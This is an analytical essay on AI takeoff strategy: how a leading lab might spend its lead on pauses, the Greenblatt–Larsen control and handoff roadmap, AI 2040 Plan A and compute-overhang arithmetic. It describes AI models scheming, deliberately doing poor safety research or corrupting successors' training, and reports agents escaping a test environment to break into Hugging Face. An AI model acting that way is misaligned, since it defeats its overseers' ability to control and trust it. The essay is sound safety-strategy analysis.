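The dates in the race ending have the most quantitative support. For each step between milestones, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long people would take using software research alone, then shortened the estimate to account for how much AI would speed up the work. They think the scenario's 2027 progress could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so the two months from the committee's vote to superintelligence could be as little as twelve days or as much as ten months.

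Even these dates are partly judgment. Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast episode from August 2026, that the team finished its compute forecast early and used it in the story. The takeoff forecast came later. It influenced the spacing of the milestones but otherwise served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning, because making the story's takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant a lot of rewriting.

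The size of the lead is a guess based on one real comparison. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with OpenAI's o1, which had come out the month before. The scenario treats the real gap as wider than a month, since OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, and sets the lead at six months for mid-2026. It also includes a successful theft of the weights, chosen as a plausible event, which shrinks the lead to two months. A security forecast on the scenario's website covers how hard such a theft would be.

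The slowdown ending depends much more on judgment. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, then returned to the committee's vote and wrote the most likely path from there to people staying in control. The length of the slowdown, the cooperation of the rival companies' bosses and the success of the new alignment method all follow from choosing that outcome, so the four-month delay isn't a prediction of what a slowdown would achieve. They say they don't recommend the ending as a plan, although they consider slowing down better than racing.

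Lifland said the hardest part was writing a good ending that would still work if two or three months of slowing down weren't enough to solve alignment. He and his coauthors tried for some time, but everything they came up with seemed unrealistic because it required too much luck in international politics. In the ending they published, OpenBrain has barely enough time, and its researchers never become very confident that the AI is aligned. When Safer-4 reaches superintelligence in April, some of them beg for more time, but the company refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

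## When should a leader spend its lead?

A leader can spend each month of its lead only once. Against a rival on the same path, a month's pause shortens the lead by the same amount at the start of takeoff as near the end. So the timing depends on when a month of safety work is most valuable and whether the leader will still have that month of lead later.

### What a month buys early and late

The main reason to wait is that AI labor gets more productive. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen give rough estimates of this effect in an alignment roadmap that supplements *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 Plan A scenario. They measure progress by how much AI multiplies the labor going into AI research. While that multiplier rises from 3 to 15, they expect safety research to go about three times as fast on average as it would without AI. In one version of the estimate, the speedup of safety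 research equals the multiplier raised to the power 0.6.

Safety research speeds up less than capabilities research because its results are harder to check and its researchers are less sure what they are looking for. But a given amount of extra labor probably helps safety research more. The table applies the 0.6 rule to a three-month pause.

| Stage at which the company pauses | Multiplier on AI research labor | Speedup of safety research | Safety work done, in months at the pace without AI |
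| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI first becomes very useful for research | 3 | 1.9 | 6 |
| AI outperforms the company's best programmers | 15 | 5.1 | 15 |
| AI is just capable enough for a handoff, Larsen's low guess | 5 | 2.6 | 8 |
| The same, Larsen's high guess | 100 | 16 | 48 |

A handoff is the point at which a developer lets AI systems manage further AI development and its safety. The value in the last row is probably too high, since Greenblatt and Larsen expect safety research to lag further behind once the multiplier passes 15.

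Waiting also lets researchers study models closer to the dangerous ones. A central worry is scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives its developers to pursue its own goals. Researchers can study stand-ins, such as models trained to act like schemers, but the results may not apply to real schemers. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with low confidence, that half the value of this kind of research would come from studying AIs that scheme without direct training to do so, and only a sixth from studying AIs trained to act that way. AIs that can scheme competently will probably appear only late.

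Late AI labor could even gain more time by developing ways to verify an international agreement or producing demonstrations of risk that persuade governments to act. Greenblatt and Larsen think AI may not be very useful for much of this until well after the multiplier reaches 3.

One reason not to wait is that the lead may disappear. By the 0.6 rule, a month at a multiplier of 15 yields about 2.6 times as much safety work as a month at a multiplier of 3. A company at a multiplier of 3 that cared only about the amount of safety work should save a month of lead until the multiplier reaches 15 if the chance of still having it then is more than about 38%. A rival might steal the leader's best model, so it isn't obvious that the chance of keeping the lead is high.

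A month of pause is also more dangerous if it comes late. The company keeps its AIs running during the pause because it needs them as alignment researchers. If they are misaligned, they could corrupt the training of their successors or deliberately do poor safety research, the two dangers that Greenblatt and Larsen rank highest.

A made-up example shows how the two concerns combine. Suppose spending a month of lead early lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 1 percentage point, and spending it late lowers the chance by 2.6 points. Spending it late also adds some risk. If the company has a 70% chance of still having the month later, waiting is better as long as the added risk is below about 1.2 points. If the chance is 40%, the added risk has to be below about 0.1 points.

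### The roadmap's four phases

Greenblatt and Larsen consider a scenario in which a responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months, a slightly wider range than in Greenblatt's Plan C. The company's leaders are willing to slow down for several months but lean toward proceeding, and they accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning.

Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft that readers should treat as internal research notes. They say the company has too few resources for the roadmap to provide a high degree of safety, and that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome. They still recommend it for a company in this position, but they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable.

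| Phase | When it starts | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Preparation | Already under way | AI is too weak to pose major existential risks directly or to transform safety research, and the company gets ready for when it can |
| 2. Mitigation and elicitation | AI multiplies research labor more than threefold | The company guards against its own AIs while getting as much safety work out of them as it can |
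| 3. Pause | By default, when AI is just capable enough for a handoff | The company stops raising general capability and spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy |
| 4. After the handoff | The company puts AI in charge of further development | People at the company no longer need an overall strategy |

The second phase can also start when AI can do virtually all of a fairly senior research engineer's job as it was in early 2025. By one measure, it may have started already. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain, which would pass the threshold, but their estimate is probably too high.

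In the second phase the company relies on oversight measures meant to prevent serious harm even from an AI that intends it. It also creates and studies misaligned models, and builds tests of whether AI behaves well on tasks like those it will do after a handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen think building these tests and evaluations could be most of the difficulty. A company can do much of that work in the first phase without slowing down, and so without spending any of its lead.

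The threshold for the pause is called Min-H, short for minimum handoff. An AI reaches Min-H when its general abilities would be enough for a safe handoff if it were also aligned and its developers improved a few narrow skills. It must at least be able to automate AI research and technical safety work. A model that reaches Min-H can still be badly misaligned, and the purpose of the pause is to fix that.

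The reasons for stopping at this level are only partly spelled out, but the argument seems to be that before Min-H, waiting longer to stop provides more and better AI labor for safety. After Min-H, the AI could already do all the relevant work if it were trustworthy, so further capability adds danger without removing an obstacle. Greenblatt and Larsen also think that once AI can do everything people do in managing a takeoff, and do it faster, an aligned AI will manage it better than people can. The argument assumes that the danger before Min-H is fairly low as long as the oversight works.

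The threshold is very uncertain. Larsen's 80% interval for the multiplier at Min-H runs from 5 to 100. A handoff requires AI that is good at research whose results are hard to check, including questions close to philosophy. Current AI is worse at this kind of work than at coding. If that gap persists, AI research could be going extremely fast by the time AI is ready for a handoff. In the discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A*, the group's announcement of the scenario, one co-author agrees that making AI this competent at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wishes the group had thought about it more carefully.

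### When to slow down earlier or later than the default

Greenblatt and Larsen give three conditions for slowing down before Min-H. The first is a large lead. For example, a company with a 12-month lead that expects to need four months at Min-H and two afterwards can spend the other six earlier. They consider such a large lead unlikely in the world they describe.

Weak security can also favor slowing down early. If China's progress comes mostly from stolen American models and methods, and American companies have agreed not to race each other, a slowdown by the leader would leave China less to steal. China would then slow down too, so Greenblatt and Larsen think an early slowdown would use up very little of the lead. American companies could go only as fast as China would by default, and might never need a full pause.

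The third is that oversight may stop working before Min-H. Greenblatt and Larsen define a second threshold, Max-C, as the highest capability at which the company can still control its AIs while keeping the burden tolerable. They expect Max-C to lie above Min-H but aren't sure. If it lies below, continuing to Min-H means running AIs that the company can't reliably contain. Even then, they think a company with a short lead probably does better to accept some of this risk, rather than stop at Max-C, to have more time for the handoff.

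This third case is the hardest to accept, because the company would be relying on its AIs for safety research just when it could no longer check them. They also mention a more extreme option, in which a desperate company drops most of its oversight early, hopes that its AIs aren't scheming, and saves the effort for the handoff.

Going past Min-H before a handoff makes sense in other cases. A company might trust its method for preventing scheming in more capable models but still have work to do before the handoff. It might need stronger AI for an alternative to the handoff, such as improving human intelligence. Or a small safety team might be unable to stop its company from training stronger models and would have to do what it can with them.

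More capable AI might also speed up safety research, but Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that this is a good reason to continue, because people have to understand the research to know that it is correct, and smarter AI doesn't make them understand it any faster. If they are right, the case for waiting is also weaker, because a high multiplier would produce safety work faster than people could check it. The table's 48-month figure assumes that people can keep up.

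### Why some of the lead stays unspent

After a handoff, the AIs in charge still have to build more capable successors and keep each generation aligned while less careful rivals catch up. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore say the pause should use most of the lead but not all of it.

The lead arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much to keep. Let L be the lead in months, E the time spent slowing down early and P the length of the pause. Suppose a rival would need W months for the progress that remains after the handoff, and the AIs in charge need N times as long because they take more care. The leader stays ahead only if

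$$E + P + (N-1)W \le L$$

If the remaining stretch would take two months at full speed and the AIs go at half speed, the company needs to keep two months of its lead in reserve. A six-month lead leaves four months for the pause and any earlier slowdown. A one-month lead is shorter than the reserve, so the company's AIs would have to move faster than is safe even if it skipped the pause.

The pause should be longer if there are signs that the AIs are scheming and shorter if there are signs that a rival is closer. Both kinds of evidence could easily appear at once, and the roadmap has no formula for that case.

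The reserve also depends on how the company expects the race to end. If it finds a way to keep very capable AI aligned that takes little extra time or resources, it can give the method to its rivals, who would have little reason to refuse. If the method takes a lot of either, rivals in a hurry won't use it, and the leader has to stay ahead while spending time and resources that they don't. Greenblatt and Larsen also consider having governments restrain the rivals, or sabotaging them. Their examples of sabotage include the leading company taking over the world, which many people would also consider a disaster.

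Others have asked for far more time after a handoff. A commenter on Sam Bowman's *The Checklist: What Succeeding at AI Safety Will Involve*, a plan for how an AI company could handle takeoff, thinks AIs that could replace human experts ideally wouldn't be much smarter than the best people, and would make up for it with speed and knowledge. The commenter would aim for more than three years before staying competitive required substantially superhuman AI, which a lead of at most 12 months can't provide.

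### Letting rivals overtake

The leader could also stop raising capability for good, an option Greenblatt and Larsen call self-immolation. The company would put all its resources into safety and handoff preparation, and give its results to whichever developer makes the handoff.

A leader that drops out of the race doesn't delay the point at which some company builds dangerous AI. If a rival is three months behind and needs three months to cross the controllable window, it reaches the far end in six months either way. During those six months, the leader can put all of its labor and compute into safety, because it no longer has to use any for capabilities to stay ahead. But it would be studying models at the level where it stopped, so its methods might not work on the rival's later ones.

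Greenblatt and Larsen also think that giving up the race would show governments and competitors that the company is serious about the danger, because it would be giving up so much. They take seriously the objection that rivals may not use the methods they receive, but warn that this is a convenient belief for a company that wants to keep racing. They think chief executives would almost certainly refuse, but that people might look back on self-immolation as the obviously moral choice.

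Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) includes a similar option. In this essay from Redwood Research, the AI safety organization where Greenblatt also works, a hypothetical responsible company called Magma can aim to let competitors overtake it, an outcome Clymer calls self-destruction. He also advises against slowing down early. Magma scales up aggressively and spends most of its safety resources on preparation until AI meaningfully accelerates its software research. That point comes at roughly the start of Greenblatt and Larsen's second phase, so his advice to scale aggressively ends well before Min-H.

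### The case for stopping earlier

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, accepts that slowing down matters most later but says that we should probably slow down now. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. He thinks the world doesn't yet have the security, governance and risk management it would need to stop later, when stopping matters most, and that an early slowdown would give it time to build them. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

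His argument points to work that the table of research speedups leaves out. AI labor can speed up experiments, but it may do much less to speed up passing laws, reaching agreements between companies, or building the habit of stopping when a test fails. If this work takes a fixed number of months, an early month is worth as much for it as a late one, and the work is no use if it finishes after the pause should have started. But a leader that slows down early on its own still uses up some of its lead, which no developer would have to do if they all slowed down now.

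Some people inside the companies also doubt that they can keep going until Min-H. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wrote this after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One incident doesn't show where Max-C lies, but this one makes it harder to assume that risk is low before Min-H, because AI at the time was presumably still short of Min-H.

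A company that plans to stop late also has to notice when it has reached its stopping point. In the ten-doublings example at r = 2, a two-week delay in testing would be long enough to miss the last five doublings, including Min-H if it fell among them. Stopping late can also mean returning to an earlier model, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to scale past the thresholds too quickly and then hand off by accident, as people become too slow to follow what is happening.

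Pausing at Min-H by default also assumes that a handoff is acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes a growing dispute about this. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants people to keep control, and to use monitoring and aligned AI to hold misaligned AI below the level at which it could endanger the world. This would require limiting the pace of progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce a limit. Mowshowitz knows of no better alternative to a handoff, apart from not building superintelligent AI. For a company that rules out a handoff, reaching Min-H has much less value, and stopping well below Max-C would make more sense.

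*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists several ways restraint could backfire, including losing ground to authoritarian governments and a backlash against a badly judged effort that brings no gain in safety. The risk of backlash matters most for deciding when to pause. If a company paused at a multiplier of 3 and nothing alarming turned up, its leaders might find it harder to get support for a second pause at 15.

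With a very short lead, even good timing may not help much. In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo recorded in July 2026, Rodriguez and Cox report his view that alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months and probably not in time. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra* (2026), Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, about 40% of them staff at leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop more safely. The typical answers were about three months and a third of that lead, or about one month. By the 0.6 rule, one month would yield about five months' worth of safety research at the pace without AI if the multiplier is 15, and about two months' worth if it is 3.

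## What changes if rivals slow down together?

A leader that slows down alone gains at most about as much time as its lead, because its rivals keep their normal pace. If they slow down too, the lead lasts longer. Suppose the leader goes N times slower than normal and its nearest rival, L months behind, goes $N_r$ times slower. The rival draws level after

$$D = \frac{L}{1/N_r - 1/N}\ \text{months}$$

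If a developer with a three-month lead slows to one-sixth of its normal speed and its rival doesn't slow down, the rival catches up in 3.6 months. If the rival also slows, to a third of its normal speed, catching up takes 18 months, which is enough time for the leader to stretch a two-month takeoff to 12 months. If both slow to one-sixth speed, the rival never catches up, so the size of the lead no longer matters.

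A joint slowdown has two other limits, which are how long the agreement holds and how far ahead its members are of anyone outside it, including members' own secret projects.

### Ten more years in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed attempt to work out what such an agreement could look like. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction.

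The two governments begin with a temporary halt. They trace existing chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones, and move them into data centers that both sides can inspect. Then they set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. Companies may still look for better algorithms, but they must publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. As a result, software progress slows sharply while compute keeps growing.

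| Start of year | What happens | Total compute, relative to 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | The deal takes effect | 1 |
| 2033 | Governments are raising the ceiling | About 100 |
| 2035 | Capability pauses at about the level of top human experts | About 1,000 |
| 2040 | Handoff, then superintelligence | About 10,000 |

The compute column is based on growth rates from one of the scenario's supplements, which Davidson quotes in his critique for Forethought. Compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, then by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. The table uses the midpoint, 0.2, for the later period.

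The pause at expert level lasts about five years, compared with a few months in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap for a single leader. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that safety during these years would rest mainly on keeping the AIs in data centers they couldn't escape. Huge numbers of AIs would work on alignment there until people trusted them enough for a handoff.

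The scenario combines an AI slowdown with building 10,000 times as much compute, and one of its authors gives two main reasons. First, inspectors can count and guard chips, but algorithms leak. Second, extra compute lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable English instead of strings of numbers. He thinks the amount of useful safety research matters more than the length of the delay, so five well-used years could reduce the risk more than ten years stuck at a low level of capability.

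### How long an agreement might last

*A short summary of AI 2040* predicts that the agreement would weaken over time, so it doesn't recommend a longer delay. It cites the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which fell apart after about thirty years. Alexander adds that training a dangerous AI will get cheaper, until someone could do it on hidden university-scale hardware and inspectors could no longer rule out cheating.

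Hidden chips could also end the delay earlier. Alexander reports that inspectors might miss 1.5% of existing chips. One of the scenario's authors estimates that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. The AI Futures Project assumes one branch of the scenario in which a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research and development.

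The secret project then has 200 times less compute than the world's legitimate research would have used. If each tenfold cut in compute slows progress fivefold, which is within the group's range, the project would be about 40 times slower and would need ten years to make three months of normal progress. This roughly agrees with the group's own calculation, reported by Alexander, that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

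Published research would help secret projects. One author estimates that 38% of capability progress would leak to them if companies published nearly all their training methods, compared with 7% if researchers worked in sealed facilities. He assumes that half of the progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute.

The authors put rough odds on all this:

- There is about a 50% chance that the agreement breaks down or degrades significantly in its first ten years.
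- There is about a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force its members to abandon it.
- One author gives a 95% chance of a great future if the world carries out the ten-year plan well. He gives 50% for ten years of crude compute caps that don't exempt safety research, and 20% for no slowdown.

The 95% applies only if the agreement survives. If the two risks are independent, the agreement avoids both in 40% of cases. The chance of a great future would then be 38% even if every failure ended in disaster, nearly twice the 20% he estimates for no slowdown. But these are one person's judgments, and the conclusion depends heavily on the 20%. For someone who thinks a good outcome is 60% likely without a slowdown, the plan would improve the odds only if things still went fairly well when the agreement failed.

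The odds also give a rough expected delay. If the agreement has a 50% chance of failing within ten years and the risk is spread evenly, it has about a 7% chance of failing each year. On average, it would hold for about 7.2 of the ten years, or 6.5 if we add the risk from secret projects. Either figure is more than twenty times the delay a single leader could gain from a three-month lead.

### How fast takeoff would be after a collapse

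Davidson's main objection is to what happens when the agreement fails. By then the world has far more chips than it would have had in 2030, as well as published algorithms that the consortium has banned. A country that broke the deal could exploit both overhangs almost at once by running the banned algorithms on far more compute.

He uses the group's estimate that ten times as much compute makes takeoff about five times faster. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033, so a takeoff that begins then goes 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. By 2040 compute has grown another 100-fold, and takeoff goes about 600 times faster. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks if it began in 2033 and less than a day if it began in 2040.

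The arithmetic is right, given the inputs. Three years at 0.7 factors of ten per year is 2.1, which Davidson rounds to 2. Without that rounding, the figure for 2033 would be 29 instead of 25. Four factors of ten give $5^4 = 625$. The range of 0.1 to 0.3 for later growth matters more than the rounding, because it puts the 2040 figure between about 240 and 1,600.

The larger uncertainty is in the factor of 5. The AI Futures Project's own best guess is 6, with a range from 3.5 to 8, and small differences multiply over four steps:

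| Speedup per tenfold increase in compute | Speedup in 2033 | Speedup in 2040 | Length of a one-year takeoff in 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 | 12 | 150 | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 25 | 625 | 14 hours |
| 6 | 36 | 1,300 | 7 hours |
| 8 | 64 | 4,100 | 2 hours |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 2.3 per step but 27 after four steps.

### Whether the factor holds over four steps

The factor of 6 comes from a power law that assumes a constant elasticity, which the group checked only for cuts of about tenfold. The formula also gives a result for a 10,000-fold increase in chips, but nobody has evidence on how research would go with that many.

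A good reason to expect smaller speedups at that scale is that some steps take time no matter how many chips a project has. A commenter on the forum copy of Forethought's post gives the example of a trial whose results arrive a week later. More compute allows more trials in that week, but the second round still has to wait for the first. To compress a year into a day, a project would have to avoid almost every such delay.

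If 5% of a one-year takeoff, or 18 days, is waiting that compute can't shorten, and the rest speeds up as Davidson says, a takeoff lasts 32 days instead of 15 in 2033, and 19 days instead of 14 hours in 2040. If only 1% is waiting, it lasts 18 days in 2033 and 4 days in 2040. So the 600-fold speedup is probably much too high. The 25-fold speedup is more believable, and it may already be fast enough to cause the problem, since governments rarely respond within a month.

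The figures change further because the comparison holds capability fixed, while in the scenario AI has already reached the level of top human experts by 2035. Part of the takeoff has therefore already happened under the agreement, and the speedup applies only to the rest.

The agreement also shrinks the US lead in compute. Davidson notes that the US share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. Over that period, China's compute grows about 25,000-fold and America's about 4,400-fold. If each tenfold increase in compute makes takeoff five times faster, a takeoff using all of a country's compute would become about 1,200 times faster in China and 350 times faster in the United States. China's takeoff would go from five times slower than America's to only about 1.5 times slower. An agreement that removes the limit the lead sets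 on a slowdown could therefore also remove most of the lead. Davidson worries that China could then win if the race restarted, and that this could lead to a global dictatorship.

### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

Plan A answers this objection in its supplements and with a policy called mutually assured compute destruction, as Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Most American data centers built under the deal would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and most Chinese ones would be in Canada. Chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival. The aim is to make progress reversible, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with Kokotajlo. If the deal failed, each side would lose the new chips and go back to a reserve about the size it had before.

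If this worked and the deal then collapsed, takeoff would run at roughly its 2030 speed, apart from the effect of better algorithms. Davidson doubts it would work in time. A three-day delay in detecting a restarted takeoff would use up a fifth of one that lasted two weeks, and a 14-hour takeoff would be over before it was detected. The country that broke the deal could also copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before losing its data centers.

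He is most concerned that the other side wouldn't follow through. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the data centers, knowing it would lose its own too, or it could keep them and race. Destroying them would do enormous damage to both economies and reduce China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth. China would choose this only if it were still convinced that a fast takeoff was unacceptably dangerous. The plan needs each side to be willing to strike, unlike nuclear deterrence, which works because neither side wants to.

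One of the scenario's authors agrees about the stakes, writing that a collapse with the chips intact could easily leave the world at more risk than no slowdown would have. He and Davidson disagree mostly about whether governments would destroy the chips.

How much the overhang matters also depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson points out that if takeoff would almost certainly have led to extinction, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. But if scarce compute would have prevented a software-driven takeoff, with extinction risk at only 10%, the extra chips could cause the explosion that the deal was meant to prevent. So a high σ, meaning that AI labor easily replaces compute, favors Plan A on this point, because takeoff would have been fast anyway. The overhang does more harm if σ is low.

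The danger of a takeoff also depends on more than its speed. A takeoff in 2033 would begin with three more years of alignment research than one in 2030, and developers might choose not to go as fast as they could. These points don't resolve Davidson's objection, but they do mean that a takeoff 25 times faster isn't 25 times as dangerous.

### An earlier model of the same problem

A simpler model, written for the debate over whether to pause AI, supports a similar warning for a different reason. It adds the logarithms of training spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and takeoff begins when the total reaches a fixed threshold, equivalent to $10^{36}$ units of effective compute. Each of the three has limited room left to grow. Because the threshold is fixed, pausing software progress means that takeoff starts with more spending, better hardware and more software improvements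 still to be made.

To get the speed of takeoff, multiply what remains in each pool by how fast developers use it up, then add the results. Developers use up the software pool fastest, because AI researchers can do the work. The model assumes that spending 100 times as much on training lets a company run ten times as many AI researchers afterwards, and that 100 times as many researchers produce only ten times as much research. Under these assumptions, research speed rises with the fourth root of spending.

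The simulation uses faster early investment as a stand-in for a pause on software, on the argument that the two would have similar effects. In a run that left out the growing number of AI researchers, using up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff raised the maximum speed of takeoff from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year. With that growth included, the maximum speed rose from 24 to 52. These numbers are meant to be illustrative, and several of the parameters were chosen partly so that takeoff would start around 2040. The model also leaves out any safety research done in the extra time.

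The effect has the same direction as in Davidson's model, but its size is very different. In the older model, research speed grows with the fourth root of compute, so 10,000 times the compute gives ten times the research speed, plus whatever the larger software pool adds, compared with 600 times in Davidson's. The main reason for the gap is that the older model treats compute only as a way to run AI researchers and leaves out experiments and faster training, so it probably understates the effect of more compute. Davidson's factor of 600 is too high if waiting time matters, and the true figure may well lie between the two.

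### Limiting hardware and letting software advance

Under Davidson's alternative, which reverses the plan, governments would ban new data centers and chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, takeoff would be no faster than it would have been at the start, because compute would not have grown.

Davidson names two main drawbacks. AI that gets its ability from better algorithms will probably be harder to oversee than AI that gets it from size, since the most efficient models may reason in ways people can't read. Software also leaks more easily than chips, so secret projects would benefit from much of the progress. He suggests improving security and favoring algorithms that work only at large scale or only on the specialized hardware of legitimate projects.

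The AI Futures Project replies that, under a reversible deal, it prefers progress to come mostly from compute. It counts publication as an advantage partly because companies have less reason to look for algorithms that rivals can copy immediately. But one author has conceded in a podcast that publication alone wouldn't be enough, and that regulators would have to cause most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress.

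That may be a lot to ask of regulators. A commenter under the group's announcement imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training trick that makes its model slightly smarter. By the time other countries' regulators work out what the company did, several others have copied it and nobody wants a diplomatic fight. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. Compute growing fivefold a year would cancel a twofold slowdown in about seven months, using Davidson's factor of 5 for each tenfold increase in compute. If the commenter is right, Plan A depends almost entirely on how tightly governments control the use of the new chips.

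Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and thinks the AI Futures Project isn't either. He favors starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If readable models turn out to matter a great deal, a world that has limited its chips can build more later. Going back after building 10,000 times the chips would mean destroying most of them. I think this is the strongest part of his case, because it doesn't depend on the figure of 600. It does depend on software progress staying slow enough to stop, which is the weakness the commenter describes in Plan A.

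### Compute limits alone

Another commenter under the announcement would have governments heavily restrict the supply of compute without trying to control algorithms. The commenter thinks this would buy 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Takeoff models can be used to estimate how strict the limits would have to be. If takeoff would last a year at constant compute, and a tenfold compute cut makes it six times longer, then gaining 15 years requires a cut of about 35-fold, because takeoff has to be 16 times slower. Gaining 30 years requires a cut of about 80-fold. If takeoff would last two months, the same gains require cuts of roughly 330-fold and 800-fold. These figures also extrapolate beyond a tenfold change, though less far than Davidson does.

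A freeze could have a similar effect if it came early enough. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, a freeze in 2027 caused a delay of more than a decade, but waiting until 2029 cut that to about four years. A freeze in 2030 would therefore probably be too late to match the commenter's estimate.

The estimate looks safer in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, where progress fades out without growth in compute. Limits on chips would then be enough for as long as they held. If software progress can accelerate without more compute, the same limits only lengthen takeoff by some factor.

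A more drastic version would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories, and the machines that make advanced chips. The commenter who proposed it thinks rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, and that the world could revive the agreement in that time. If the agreement collapsed, takeoff would then be slower instead of faster. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage when compute is abundant, but it might be decisive when there is almost none, especially if the project improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold during a long pause. Halting AI research while chip factories kept growing would instead build up a compute overhang and produce little safety work.

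### Months gained and months lost

Suppose takeoff would last 12 months at 2030 compute, and an agreement begins in 2030 but later collapses, while the chips made in the meantime still exist. The net gain is the number of months the agreement held, minus the number of months by which the extra compute shortens takeoff.

In calendar time, the agreement gains more than it loses almost regardless of when it fails, because it can't lose more than the 12 months. If it collapses after three years, it gains 36 months and loses about 11.5. But each lost month could produce more safety research, because AI would be more capable during takeoff. The table adjusts for this with the 0.6 rule from Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap. For illustration, it uses a 15-fold increase in research labor from AI during the agreement and a 100-fold increase during takeoff, which make safety research about 5 times and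 16 times as fast as it would be without AI.

| Deal collapses at the start of | Months gained | Length of takeoff afterwards | Months lost | Safety work gained | Safety work lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2031 | 12 | 3.9 months | 8.1 | 61 | 128 |
| 2033 | 36 | 15 days | 11.5 | 183 | 183 |
| 2040 | 120 | 14 hours | 12 | 610 | 190 |

The last two columns are in months of work at the pace without AI.

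On these numbers, the agreement has to last about three years to produce a net gain in safety work. A deal that fails after a year is worse than no deal, because compute has already grown fivefold and people have had little time to use the delay. If the paper's odds of failure are spread evenly over time, the chance of the deal failing within the first three years is about 19%.

The break-even point depends heavily on how long takeoff would have lasted. If it would have lasted only two months, the agreement is a net gain from the start, because there is so little to lose. If it would have lasted three years, the agreement has to survive for more than nine to break even. Destroying the chips brings the break-even point forward. With a 12-month takeoff and an even chance that governments follow through, it falls from three years to a little over one, and the chance that the agreement fails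 before then falls to about 8%.

The table probably overstates the value of the lost months, because people may not be able to check research that AI produces 16 times as fast. It also undervalues the later years of the agreement, when far more AIs would be working on safety than a multiplier of 15 implies. But it may also make the agreement look better than it is, because it counts a month of safety work as equally useful whenever it happens. Research from 2032 may not apply to the systems that a two-week takeoff produces, and two weeks would be too short to check whether it does.

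## How do the leads and pauses of 2026 compare with those in the models?

Most plans for a single leader assume a lead of two to nine months, and the equations treat a pause as a complete stop to research. In 2026, public measurements put leads at roughly seven weeks to seven months, depending on the rival and the test, and no company stopped all its research.

### How far ahead the leading models are

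Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index from March 2023 to June 2026. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days. None of the next 17 models to take first place held it for 100 days, and the median was about seven weeks.

That median is for individual models, and a company can stay ahead for longer. OpenAI led for more than six months with two successive models, o1-mini for 96 days and then o1 for 98. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, however small the difference. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released 47 days earlier. OpenAI was nominally still ahead, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either score.

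The gap is wider for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best ones come mostly from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher. Measured in points, it averaged 8, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The estimate therefore ranges from four to eight and a half months, depending on the method.

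Public benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference may arise because companies that host open models run them in degraded form.

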